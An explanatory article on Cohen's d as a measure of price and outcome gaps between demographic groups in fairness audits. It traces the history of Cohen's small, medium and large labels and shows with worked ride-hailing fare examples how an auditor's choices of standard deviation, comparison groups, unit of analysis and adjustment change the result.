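# Cohen's d as a measure of group disparities in prices and other outcomes, and the limits of the small, medium and large labels in fairness audits

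## What Cohen's d measures

Cohen's d measures the size of the difference between two groups' averages. It divides that difference by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual values spread around their mean, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half an SD apart. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it for planning studies in the behavioural sciences, and labelled values of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People who check prices and computer models for gaps between demographic groups have since adopted both the statistic and the labels. Lenders in the United States call it the standardised mean difference (SMD).

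### Fairness audits of prices

A fairness audit of prices compares what different demographic groups pay for the same kind of thing, such as a car ride, an insurance policy or a loan. The auditor collects prices that a company has charged or quoted and assigns each one to a group. This is often hard because many companies don't record their customers' race. Auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as the law firm Relman Colfax did when it examined an online lending platform in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). They can also use the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood, in which case the audit compares areas rather than individuals.

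Some audits are academic projects, while others are done to satisfy a regulator. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, note that firms in Colorado and New York State must now show regulators that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups. US lenders have had a similar duty for about fifty years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and found that every regulated lender the interviewees described had a unit responsible for fair lending.

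An audit of this kind first finds a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a narrower idea, and in US law it takes two forms. Disparate treatment is a decision based on a protected characteristic such as race, or on a close stand-in for one. Disparate impact arises when a rule that is neutral on its face puts one group at a material disadvantage, and either the rule serves no legitimate business need or a less harmful rule would serve that need as well. Black and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, has removed liability for disparate impact from its rules on credit, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact.

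In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million car insurance policies. In Luton, where people from minority ethnic backgrounds make up 43% of the population, they report a difference in premiums of almost £300 before any adjustment. When they compared policies alike in expected claims cost, the driver's age group, rural or urban location and policy terms, the difference was £28, on a premium of £627. The first figure is a raw gap, the difference in the original unit, and the second is an adjusted gap, the difference left after comparing like with like. Neither is enough to determine whether insurers discriminated illegally. The £28 might reflect operating costs or risks missing from the insurers' claims forecasts, and the regulator's earlier enquiries to major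 insurers had found no sign of illegal price discrimination.

Adjustment can also hide disparities. Relman Colfax left creditworthiness out of the first stage of its review, reasoning that ordinary credit criteria can themselves cause a disparate impact and that adjusting for them assumes in advance that no fairer criterion exists. It found a material gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, which it treated as a reason to look for a less discriminatory model, not as proof of a violation.

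A comparison of average prices may not even show which group is treated unfairly. US fair lending law allows loan prices to differ because of credit risk, so *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compares the profits on loans to each group instead of the rates borrowers pay. If rates reflect risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn about the same. The lender studied earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to other racial groups, and less on loans to men than on loans to women. By that test, its pricing favoured Black borrowers and men, regardless of the average rates.

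### The definition and the fare example

In *A Power Primer* (1992), Cohen defines d as the difference between two means, divided by the standard deviation within the population. An auditor with a sample of prices has two standard deviations to hand, one for each group, and the usual course is to combine them into a pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 2 − mean of group 1) / s

s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

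Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The second formula squares each standard deviation, averages the squares with more weight on the larger group, and takes the square root. Pooling makes most sense when the two standard deviations are similar. An auditor can reasonably use a different standard deviation, which can give a different value of d for the same prices.

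Take an invented case, the fare example. An auditor has 1,000 ride-hailing trips from each of two groups of neighbourhoods. The mean fare is $15.00 in the first group and $16.20 in the second. Fares in the first have a standard deviation of $5.50 and fares in the second $6.46, which pool to $6.00. The raw gap is $1.20, and

d = (16.20 − 15.00) / 6.00 = 0.20

The sign of d depends only on the order of subtraction. Here a positive d means that the second group pays more, and reversing the order would give −0.20 for the same fares. Cohen used absolute values because the significance tests in question cover differences in either direction. An auditor needs the direction and has to state it in words, because conventions vary and a higher value can be good or bad. For example, a higher interest rate is bad for the borrower, but a higher credit limit is usually good.

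### What a d of 0.20 looks like

If fares in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation of $6, the curves cross at $15.60, halfway between the two means and a tenth of a standard deviation from each. About 46% of trips in the group with the higher mean fare cost less than $15.60, and about 46% of trips in the other group cost more. The sum of these percentages, about 92%, is the overlap, meaning the area that the two curves share.

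A second conversion compares two trips, one drawn at random from each group. Over many draws, the fare from the group with the higher average fare exceeds the other by an average of $1.20, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or $8.49. The difference is above zero 56% of the time. Statisticians call this chance the probability of superiority, or the common language effect size. It would be 50% at a d of zero.

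The same calculation works for any value of d. The last column of the table below gives the share of trips in the higher-fare group that cost more than the lower-fare group's mean fare.

| d | Raw gap if the SD is $6 | Overlap | Probability of superiority | Dearer-group trips above the cheaper group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $0.60 | 96% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.20 | $1.20 | 92% | 56% | 58% |
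| 0.30 | $1.80 | 88% | 58% | 62% |
| 0.50 | $3.00 | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.80 | $4.80 | 69% | 71% | 79% |

Other sources may give a lower figure for the overlap. Social Science Statistics, a teaching website, gives about 85% for a d of 0.2. That figure fits a different definition, the area the two curves share divided by the total area they cover (0.92 / (2 − 0.92) = 0.85). Both figures are correct, but a report should state which definition it uses.

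Actual fares have a floor and a long tail of expensive rides, so they don't follow a normal curve. A normal curve with a mean of $15 and a standard deviation of $6 would put about six trips in a thousand below zero dollars. The conversions are therefore approximate, and the size of the error depends on where the gap comes from. If 95 in every 100 trips in the more expensive neighbourhoods follow the same price distribution as trips elsewhere, and the other five carry a $24 surcharge, the mean gap is still $1.20. The surcharges widen the spread, so d falls to 0.17, for which the normal formula gives a probability of superiority of 55%. The true figure is 52%, because most riders in those neighbourhoods pay no more than anyone else and a few pay much more, a pattern that neither the average nor d reveals.

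An auditor who has the individual fares can avoid the assumption by using a computer to compare each fare in one group with each fare in the other. This gives the common language effect size, which is the chance that a case drawn from one sample exceeds a case drawn from the other. Psychometrica, a website of statistical calculators, describes it as a measure that does not require a particular distribution. *One App to Rule Them All*, a guide with a calculator, covers 67 other measures for two-group comparisons, including several for the tails of distributions, and notes that researchers still tend to rely on the d family alone.

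### Statistical significance and practical importance

None of this depends on how many trips the auditor collected. Statistical significance does. A gap is statistically significant when it would be unlikely if only chance were at work, and by common convention "unlikely" means a probability (the p-value) of 5% or less. For two groups of equal size n, the usual test statistic is

t = d × √(n / 2)

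and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. With 100 trips in each group, the fare example gives a t of 1.4, and the auditor cannot rule out chance. With 1,000 trips in each, t is 4.5 and the p-value is below one in 100,000. The gap is $1.20 in both cases. With a million trips in each group, a gap of two cents would pass the test.

Samples of about that size are normal in this field, so a significant result alone does little to show how large a difference is. Schmidt, Siskin and Mansur (2018), in *How Data Scientists Help Regulators and Banks Ensure Fairness*, warn that with thousands or millions of observations nearly any difference can reach significance. Huang and Hooker note the opposite risk, that a small sample can leave a genuine violation undetected. In *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), the American Statistical Association states the general principle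 that a p-value does not measure "the size of an effect or the importance of a result".

A gap is practically important if it is large enough to matter to the people affected or to a decision. Lenders and courts call this "practical significance", and Relman Colfax says it depends on whether a court, regulator or company would have reason for serious concern. The £28 a year left over in Luton was statistically significant, but whether that is too much is a separate judgement that data on millions more policies would not help anyone make.

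Cohen's d is useful here because, unlike t, it does not grow with the sample size. However, it measures the size of a price gap only relative to the spread of prices. The $1.20 gap in the example would give a d of 0.40 if fares had a standard deviation of $3 and 0.10 if they had a standard deviation of $12, even though the riders would pay the same amount extra in both cases.

### Why standardise at all

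Dividing by a standard deviation removes the unit. Cohen used the example of IQ scores, which have a standard deviation of 15, so a gap of 7.5 points is a d of 0.5. Few people have a sense of how large a gap of 7.5 IQ points is, and another test may use a different scale. Once both gaps are in standard deviations, a researcher can compare them or pool results from many studies into one estimate. Schmidt and colleagues recommend d to banks because it is comparable across outcomes. A lender may have to examine default scores, interest rates and credit lines, which share no unit.

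Prices are already in units that readers understand. A task force on statistical practice in psychology advised researchers to prefer the plain difference when the units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day, and dollars per trip surely qualify. For an audit of fares in one city, d is therefore an optional addition to the raw gap. It measures the gap relative to the ordinary variation in fares, which can be worth knowing, but it doesn't show what anyone paid. It is more clearly useful for comparing fares with waiting times, or for comparing cities whose fares are in different currencies. Even then, equal values of d mean only that the gaps are equal relative to spread, and a d of 0.20 in taxi fares can be a very different burden on a household from a d of 0.20 in mortgage rates.

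### How the measure reached audits

Cohen's d came into fairness work in two ways, one of which was through the psychology of prejudice. Researchers used effect sizes to report results of the Implicit Association Test, published in 1998, which measures how strongly people associate social groups with particular attributes. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test and its effect size to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) defines this effect size as the difference between two mean associations divided by a standard deviation. A study of ride-hailing fares in Chicago then cited both uses of effect sizes as precedents for applying Cohen's d to prices.

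The other route was through statistical experts who advise US lenders. In 2018 three of them, Schmidt and colleagues, recommended the SMD for model outputs on a continuous scale, and they noted that it was better known as Cohen's d. For yes-or-no decisions they kept an older measure, the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's rate. Relman Colfax later used both measures in its review of Upstart, with Bernard Siskin, one of the three, as its statistical consultant. By the time Black and colleagues conducted their interviews, practitioners were naming both as standard tests for disparate impact.

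## Where the labels small, medium and large came from

Cohen devised the labels to help psychologists decide how many people to study. In the early 1960s many psychologists used a rule of thumb, such as 20 people per group. Few considered statistical power, the chance of getting a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists.

### The 1962 survey

To find out how much this mattered, Cohen surveyed the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. *READER'S DIGEST*, a Replication Index blog post about the survey, describes how he took 2,088 tests of important hypotheses from 70 articles. He calculated the power of each test for three assumed effect sizes, because power depends on the true size of the effect, which nobody knew. He called the three sizes small, medium and large. For a difference between two means, they were d values of 0.25, 0.50 and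 1.00.

Average power was 18% for a small effect, 48% for a medium one and 83% for a large one, so a psychologist looking for a medium effect had about an even chance of finding it. The labels here described how easy an effect was to detect. Replication Index stresses that practical importance is a separate matter. Its example is a rise of 4 degrees in average temperature, which is small compared with Toronto's yearly range of about −10 to 40 degrees but could have huge consequences.

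Cohen later lowered the values for small and large to 0.20 and 0.80, so a d of 0.90, which fell short of "large" in 1962, now counts as large. In *A Power Primer*, he calls such changes minor and notes that the conventions had not changed since the 1977 edition of his book.

### A default sample size

The rough tables that Cohen drew up for the survey grew into a handbook, which first appeared in 1969. In the second edition, Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, explains that power, sample size, effect size and the significance criterion are linked, so that any three of them determine the fourth. A researcher planning a study can set the criterion at the usual 5% and the power at 80%. The sample size then depends on the effect size, and the researcher has to supply that before there are any data. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed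 in each is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% criterion and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving d quadruples the sample. The exact figures in *A Power Primer* are 393 people per group for a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one. A researcher with no idea what to expect could choose a label and read off a number.

The 80% power target is also one of Cohen's conventions, which he called "arbitrary but reasonable". Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen’s Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, note that he didn't ask for more power because the larger samples required would exceed most researchers' resources. They argue that this explains the choice but doesn't justify it, and that readers easily confuse the explanation with a justification. Readers can make the same mistake with the effect size labels if they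 take values that are convenient for planning studies as findings about which effects matter.

### Why 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8

Cohen set the medium value first, intending it to represent an effect "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful ...". He set small noticeably lower, but not so low as to be trivial, and large as far above medium as small was below it. A small effect had to be detectable despite measurement error, and a large one could not be so obvious that there was no need to test for it.

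Cohen illustrated the values with differences in girls' average heights at different ages. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds differed by about half an inch, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 inches, so d was 0.24, approximately a small effect. Girls aged 14 and 18 differed by about an inch, with a standard deviation of 2 inches, so d was 0.5, a medium effect. For girls aged 13 and 18, d was 0.8, a large effect. He also used differences in IQ scores, which were small between twins and other people, medium between professionals and managers (about 8 points), and large between people with doctorates and typical first-year college students.

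These comparisons help a reader picture the values but are not evidence for them. Cohen acknowledged that he chose the values subjectively, based on his own reading of research in the behavioural sciences.

### Cohen's warnings

Cohen called his definitions of small, medium and large arbitrary and described setting them as "fraught with many dangers". He wrote that the terms were relative to the field and even to the content and method of a particular study. He expected small effects in personality, social and clinical psychology, where measurement is difficult. He thought large effects were common in sociology, economics and experimental psychology, because researchers there studied powerful influences or had good control over their experiments.

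The design of a study can change d even when the difference in means stays the same. If men and women differ by 4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 16, comparing separate samples of men and women gives a d of 0.25. Comparing brothers with their own sisters removes differences between families, which lowers the effective standard deviation to about 12 and raises d to 0.33.

Cohen recommended the labels "only when no better basis for estimating the ES [effect size] index is available". A researcher who knows the outcome measure well has a better basis. For example, a psychologist testing a treatment for an intellectual disability might want to detect a gain of 10 IQ points among patients whose scores have a standard deviation of 12.5. The psychologist can calculate d as 10 / 12.5, or 0.8, without using the labels.

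Cohen was most enthusiastic about d for units that mean little outside a single study, such as points on a specially written scale of attitudes to the United Nations. He treated money differently. When he imagined that buyers of one brand had a median income $700 higher than buyers of another, he gave the effect size as $700.

Cohen also foresaw how people might misuse the labels, because he had seen them misuse the 5% criterion for significance. Researchers often treated a p-value of 6% no differently from one of 50%. His own later paper, *A Power Primer*, may have made similar misuse of the labels more likely. It condenses the handbook into five pages, with one table of effect sizes and one of sample sizes. It mentions that the definitions are subjective, but leaves out the advice to use them only as a last resort. Arslan and Zenker report that it has been cited about 60,000 times.

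### One gap, two labels

Critics of the conventions object that they are inconsistent as well as arbitrary, because the same result can earn a different label when a researcher expresses it in another statistic. Cohen also set values for the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship and runs from −1 to 1. He called an r of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. A difference between two groups can be written as a correlation by coding membership of one group as 0 and the other as 1. If the groups are equal in size,

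r = d / √(d² + 4)

The table below compares the two sets of labels. The last two columns show the total number of people needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, according to *A Power Primer*.

| Label | d | The same gap expressed as r | r with this label | People needed, using d | People needed, using r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 786 | 783 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 128 | 85 |
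| Large | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 52 | 28 |

The labels for d and r agree for small effects but differ for larger ones. A large d is equivalent to an r of 0.37, which is closer to a medium correlation than to a large one. A researcher who expects a large effect will therefore recruit 52 people if they use the label for d, but 28 if they use the label for r. Cohen conceded that neither he nor psychologists who work with correlations would ordinarily call 0.37 large.

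He nevertheless regarded the two scales as comparable. They come closer if the two groups were formed by splitting a continuous scale in the middle, as with people who have high and low anxiety. Estimating the correlation with the unsplit scale multiplies r by about 1.25, which turns 0.24 into 0.30 and 0.37 into 0.47. But many groups in a fairness audit, such as men and women, are not formed by splitting a scale.

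Demographic groups are often unequal in size too, which widens the disagreement. Cohen's general formula replaces the 4 with 1 / (pq), where p and q are the two groups' shares of the total. If one group makes up 10% of customers, a d of 0.80 corresponds to an r of 0.23. An auditor could truthfully report the same price gap as a large difference between groups or as a correlation below medium.

### Attempts to repair the labels

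One response, in Sawilowsky's *New Effect Size Rules of Thumb* (2009), was to add the labels very small (0.01), very large (1.20) and huge (2.00). He was partly concerned with Monte Carlo studies, in which statisticians test a method on many sets of artificial data. Names for a wider range of conditions are useful in those studies. But the extra labels don't connect a value of d with its consequences. In the fare example, where the standard deviation is $6, a "very small" gap is six cents a trip and a "huge" one is $12, and the dollar figures are easier to understand than the labels.

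Other researchers have tried to base the labels on data. They collect the effects reported in their field, sort them by size, and label the lower, middle and upper parts of the range small, medium and large. Gignac and Szodorai (2016), in *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, applied this method to research on how people differ in personality and ability. They objected that Cohen's guidelines rested on a qualitative impression instead of a systematic analysis. The median correlation in the 87 meta-analyses they collected was 0.19, well below Cohen's medium of 0.30.

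Several competing sets of labels now exist. The *interpret_cohens_d* function (2025) in effectsize, a package for the statistical software R, lets users choose among them. The threshold for a large d is 0.63 under Gignac and Szodorai's rules and 0.65 under rules drawn from social psychology. A d of 0.70 is therefore large under both, but not under Cohen's rules, which set the threshold at 0.80. An auditor who saw the result before choosing the rules could pick the set that gave the preferred label.

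Benchmarks of this kind depend on published effects being representative of real ones. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) tested this assumption in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. They drew 900 effects at random from psychology articles and compared them with 93 from preregistered studies, in which researchers had publicly recorded their methods and planned analyses before collecting data. Among the effects that could be expressed as correlations, the median was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. For comparisons between separate groups of people, the kind an audit makes, the medians were 0.34 and 0.12, equivalent to d values of about 0.72 and 0.24.

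This is probably partly because journals favour significant results and researchers can try several analyses and report the most striking. Preregistered studies may also differ in other ways. More than half of those in the sample were replications, and researchers may be more likely to preregister when they expect a small effect. Effects also varied widely between fields, and were larger in biological and experimental psychology than in social and developmental psychology. Schäfer and Schwarz concluded that psychologists should avoid general benchmarks and, for now, not rely on comparisons with published effects. They suggested looking at the effect in its original units and asking what it means in the real world.

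*Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie, 2021) objects to benchmarks based on the effect sizes found in a field, because how often an effect of a certain size occurs has little bearing on whether it is important. Better data would not remove this objection. The paper cites research on aspirin and deaths from heart attacks, where the correlation was only 0.02 but the treatment saved many lives. Its opposite example is a reading programme for schools in poor areas, which had a very large effect by the usual guidelines although pupils' academic performance did not meaningfully improve. The practice is still common, and Panzarella and colleagues found 323 peer-reviewed articles that had directly applied such benchmarks to interpret a result.

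The objection is even more serious for prices. If every ride-hailing company in a city charged one group more, a benchmark based on past audits would classify the usual overcharge as typical. Each new case would look more ordinary as the practice spread.

### The case for keeping them

The labels have a reasonable defence, and Cohen made most of it himself. He argued that all conventions are arbitrary and that we can ask only that they not be unreasonable. A psychologist with a new test may know neither its standard deviation nor how many points a treatment is likely to add. Calculating a sample size from an assumed d of 0.5 is then better than choosing one by habit. Shared values also make studies comparable. By 1988, other researchers had used Cohen's tables and similar methods in two or three dozen surveys of statistical power, in fields from medicine to market research.

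The labels can also restrain exaggeration. An author who has to report that a statistically significant d of 0.02 is far below "small" will find it harder to present the result as a major discovery. Most of this benefit comes from reporting d at all, and for prices, reporting the raw gap has the same effect. With a standard deviation of $6, a d of 0.02 is a gap of 12 cents a trip.

The label does less to prevent the opposite error of dismissing a harmful gap because it is "small". This may be the more tempting error in an audit, since the audited company would usually prefer a reassuring result.

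### Using the labels outside psychology

The 0.2 threshold is also used to check covariate balance, meaning whether the groups in an experiment are alike in characteristics such as age. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, applied it to two kinds of experiment run by Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 3,204 experiments comparing people who were eligible to see an advertisement with people who were not, 0.16% of the standardised differences exceeded 0.2. In 181,890 tests comparing versions of an advertising campaign, the figure was 22%, because Meta's software had shown the versions to different kinds of people.

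A size threshold was useful because some of the experiments were large enough to make unimportant differences statistically significant. But Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on 0.2 and that some researchers suggest 0.10. They add that the threshold came from a very different research setting and that it is unclear whether it suits digital advertising. How much an imbalance matters depends partly on the characteristic. If the outcome is sales, a difference of 0.1 in past spending could distort the comparison more than a difference of 0.3 in something unrelated to buying.

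Price audits are even further from the conditions Cohen had in mind. He offered the labels to researchers who had an unfamiliar measure and no data. An auditor usually has actual prices in a familiar unit, and so doesn't need to guess the size of the gap or the standard deviation. Sample size is rarely a problem either. Cohen prescribed 393 cases per group for a small effect, which is a tiny fraction of a ride-hailing company's weekly trips in a large city.

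Some auditors do have to plan a sample, for instance if they send test customers to collect quotes. They can still use Cohen's method, but start from an amount of money instead of a label. Suppose an auditor decides a gap of 60 cents would matter and knows that fares have a standard deviation of $6. That gap is a d of 0.10, for which the formula gives about 1,570 quotes per group. If the auditor had planned for a "small" effect of 0.20, the sample would have been a quarter of that size, with only about a 29% chance of detecting the 60-cent gap.

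Once auditors have collected the prices, they need to judge whether the gap harms anyone, and how easily a careful observer could see the gap is a poor guide to harm. Riders see only their own fares, so those who pay more may not notice even a large average gap. And because d shrinks as the spread of fares grows, a company could turn a "large" gap into a "small" one by making fares more erratic for everyone, while riders in the more expensive neighbourhoods still paid the same amount extra on average.

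## Choosing the comparison and the standard deviation

An auditor's choices can also change d without changing what anyone pays. Auditors decide which trips to include, what to average and what to adjust for, and each decision can alter the SD. In the table below, the gap stays at $1.20, as in the fare example, and only the SD changes.

| What the SD describes | SD | d | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|---|
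| All trips, including airport trips | $12.00 | 0.10 | Below small |
| Trips other than airport trips (the fare example) | $6.00 | 0.20 | Small |
| Variation left after adjusting for route and time | $2.40 | 0.50 | Medium |
| Average fares of neighbourhoods | $1.50 | 0.80 | Large |

All four rows could describe one company's fares in the same month. For example, if airport trips cost about $48 more than other trips, they need to make up only 5% of all trips to double the SD from $6 to $12. The gap stays at $1.20 as long as airport trips are equally common in both groups and their average fares also differ by $1.20 between the groups.

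### The outcome

The auditor first decides whether to compare total fares or fares per mile. The total fare is what riders pay, but it rises with distance. Suppose trips average 5 miles in the first group of neighbourhoods and 6 miles in the second. The second group then pays more per trip ($16.20 against $15.00) but less per mile ($2.70 against $3.00).

Fare per mile can mislead too. If every ride costs $5 plus $2 a mile, a one-mile trip costs $7 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile. A group that takes short trips will seem to pay too much, even though everyone pays the same tariff. The average fare per mile also depends on how it is calculated. The mean of those two rates is $4.75, but the two riders together paid $32 for 11 miles, or $2.91 a mile.

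The comparison can also use the logarithm of the fare, which turns equal percentage differences into equal distances. Logarithms suit an audit of a company that might be charging one group 8% more, while dollars suit one that might be adding a flat $1.20. If fares are lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal curve), the fare example gives a d of 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. The median fare is then 6.8% higher in the second group, although the mean fare is 8% higher, because logarithms reduce the influence of expensive trips. That can be a drawback in an audit, since expensive trips may be the ones that strain a household's budget.

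### The groups

A gap also depends on the comparison group. *The misdirection of public policy* (Simpson, 2017), a critique of effect sizes in education policy, gives the example of two farmers testing fertilisers. Both farmers' fertilised beans have a mean length of 11 cm and an SD of 1 cm. One farmer compares them with untreated beans, which average 10 cm, and reports a d of 1. The other compares them with beans grown in manure, which average 10.5 cm, and reports a d of 0.5. The smaller d doesn't show that the second fertiliser is worse.

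When a city has more than two groups, auditors must also choose which ones to compare. Suppose fares average $15.00 in mostly white neighbourhoods, $16.00 in mostly Hispanic ones and $16.20 in mostly Black ones. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods is $1.20. If the auditor instead compares Black neighbourhoods with all others, half of them white and half Hispanic, the gap is $0.70 and d falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. The gap shrinks because the baseline now includes the higher fares in Hispanic neighbourhoods.

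Neighbourhoods rarely divide neatly into two groups, so the auditor needs a cut-off. Suppose the minority share of residents is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the average fare rises in a straight line by $2.40 over that range. Splitting the neighbourhoods in half gives a gap of $1.20. The gap is $1.80 between the top and bottom quarters, and $2.16 between the top and bottom tenths. With an SD of $6, d is 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36 respectively. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, warns that sampling the extremes inflates standardised effects but barely changes the slope of the line. Here the slope is 24 cents for every ten percentage points, whichever neighbourhoods the auditor picks, which makes it worth reporting alongside any comparison of extremes.

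Limiting an audit to similar customers usually lowers the SD and raises d. Simpson simulated a teaching method that raised every pupil's score by the same amount. Across a whole year group, d was 0.5, but it was about 0.65 to 0.7 within classes that grouped pupils by ability. In lending, a gap of 0.2 percentage points in interest rates gives a d of 0.10 if rates have an SD of 2 points across all borrowers. If the SD is 0.5 points among borrowers with excellent credit, the same gap gives a d of 0.40.

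### Guessing race from names and addresses

When a company doesn't record race, mistakes in assigning customers to groups can distort the gap. Whether they make it look larger or smaller depends on why prices differ. Suppose two areas have 100 customers each, one 80% Black and the other 10% Black. An auditor who has only addresses treats everyone in the first area as Black and everyone in the second as not Black.

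Suppose Black customers make up 80% of customers in one area and 10% in another, and that in both areas they pay $16.20 while others pay $15.00. The true gap is $1.20. The average price is $15.96 in the first area and $15.12 in the second, so an auditor who compares the two averages finds a gap of only $0.84. When each group pays the same price in both areas, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the areas' Black shares, here 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

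Now suppose the price depends only on the area, and everyone pays $16.20 in the first area and $15.00 in the second. The auditor finds a gap of $1.20. But 20 customers who aren't Black live in the expensive area and 10 Black customers live in the cheaper one, so the true gap between Black customers and others is about $0.85. The same method of guessing understated the gap in the previous case and overstates it here.

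US lenders commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, used these probabilities as weights, so that a borrower with a 70% chance of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower. They repeated the analysis with each borrower assigned to their most likely group and found a similar pattern. This is a useful check on the weighting, but it cannot detect errors in the probabilities, because both versions rely on them. An auditor can test for those errors if some customers have reported their own race.

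### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what one row of the data stands for, such as a trip, a person or a neighbourhood average. Averaging fares by neighbourhood removes much of their variation, because cheap and expensive trips in the same neighbourhood offset one another. The gap between groups of neighbourhoods remains, so d rises.

To work out by how much, let σ be the SD of trip fares within each demographic group. Some of the variance, σ², lies between neighbourhoods. Call that share ρ (the Greek letter rho). The remaining share, 1 − ρ, lies between trips in the same neighbourhood. Averaging m randomly chosen trips leaves the variance between neighbourhoods unchanged and divides the rest by m, so the variance of the neighbourhood averages is

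σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If the gap is the same at both levels, dividing it by the square root of this variance gives

d(neighbourhoods) = d(trips) / √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With many trips in each neighbourhood, the term containing m almost disappears:

d(neighbourhoods) ≈ d(trips) / √ρ

If ρ is 0.0625, its square root is 0.25 and d quadruples from 0.20 to 0.80, as in the last row of the table, where the SD falls from $6.00 to $1.50. The increase is largest when neighbourhoods differ little, because averaging then removes nearly all the variation. The increase is smaller when each average covers few trips. With 15 trips per neighbourhood, d would be 0.57.

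Simpson illustrates this with a farmer who can report an effect up to 40% larger by averaging ten beans per plant instead of five. The increase reaches this maximum when ρ is zero, because doubling m then multiplies d by √2, or about 1.41.

The gap between two groups often differs depending on whether it is calculated across trips or neighbourhoods, because an average of trips gives busy neighbourhoods more weight. Suppose the second group consists of a busy neighbourhood with 900 trips at an average of $16.00 and a quiet one with 100 trips at $18.00. The average trip costs $16.20, but the average of the two neighbourhoods is $17.00. Against a comparison fare of $15.00, the gap is $1.20 across trips and $2.00 across neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood is weighted by its number of trips, the gap is $1.20 again.

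Both the trip and the neighbourhood can be legitimate units, but they measure different things. If fares and neighbourhood averages follow normal curves, a trip from the higher-priced group costs more than a trip from the other group 56% of the time, while a neighbourhood from the higher-priced group has the higher average 71% of the time. Most riders would be interested in the first figure. A planner comparing parts of a city may want the second, and should describe it as a difference between neighbourhood averages. This choice arises in the Chicago study of ride-hailing fares because it groups fares by the make-up of neighbourhoods.

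### Adjustment

Auditors usually calculate an adjusted gap with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much of the gap remains among trips that are alike in distance, time of day or other factors. Omitting a relevant factor or including an inappropriate one can bias the result. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) treat these two biases as equally important in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

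Omitted-variable bias occurs when the auditor leaves out a relevant factor that differs between the groups. If trips in the second group are half a mile longer on average and each mile costs $1.60, distance accounts for $0.80 of the $1.20 gap, leaving $0.40. If those trips are half a mile shorter, the adjusted gap is $2.00, and the unadjusted figure understates it. Jung and colleagues give the example of loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history. If this history differs by race and the auditor's data omit it, a regression can lead the auditor to infer discrimination where there is none.

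Included-variable bias occurs when the auditor adjusts for a factor that contributes to the disparity being measured. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the rule had little to do with job performance and was unlawful. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have hidden the rule's effect by comparing only employees with the same schooling. Adjusting for neighbourhood would similarly hide the effect of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

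For fares, the equivalent is adjusting for the pick-up zone when the company charges more in some zones. The adjusted gap may be zero because zone pricing is how the company charges one group more. Coots and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't use race or gender, an auditor who adjusts for all its inputs will correctly find that neither has any remaining effect. Pricing software sets the price from those inputs, so this result doesn't show whether the inputs put one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

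It isn't always obvious which factors to adjust for. A postcode can stand in for race, but it can also contain legitimate information about cost. In US lending, the law narrows the choice. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying a disparity, and courts have rejected appeals to "market forces". An auditor who adjusts interest rates for borrowers' willingness to pay would therefore remove a difference that the lender may be liable for.

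Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate what the decision-maker legitimately needs to know, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The auditor then compares the groups while adjusting only for that estimate, so a postcode counts only to the extent that it predicts default. Finally, the auditor tests how sensitive the result is to factors missing from the data. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one, and the disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that adjusted for all the available factors.

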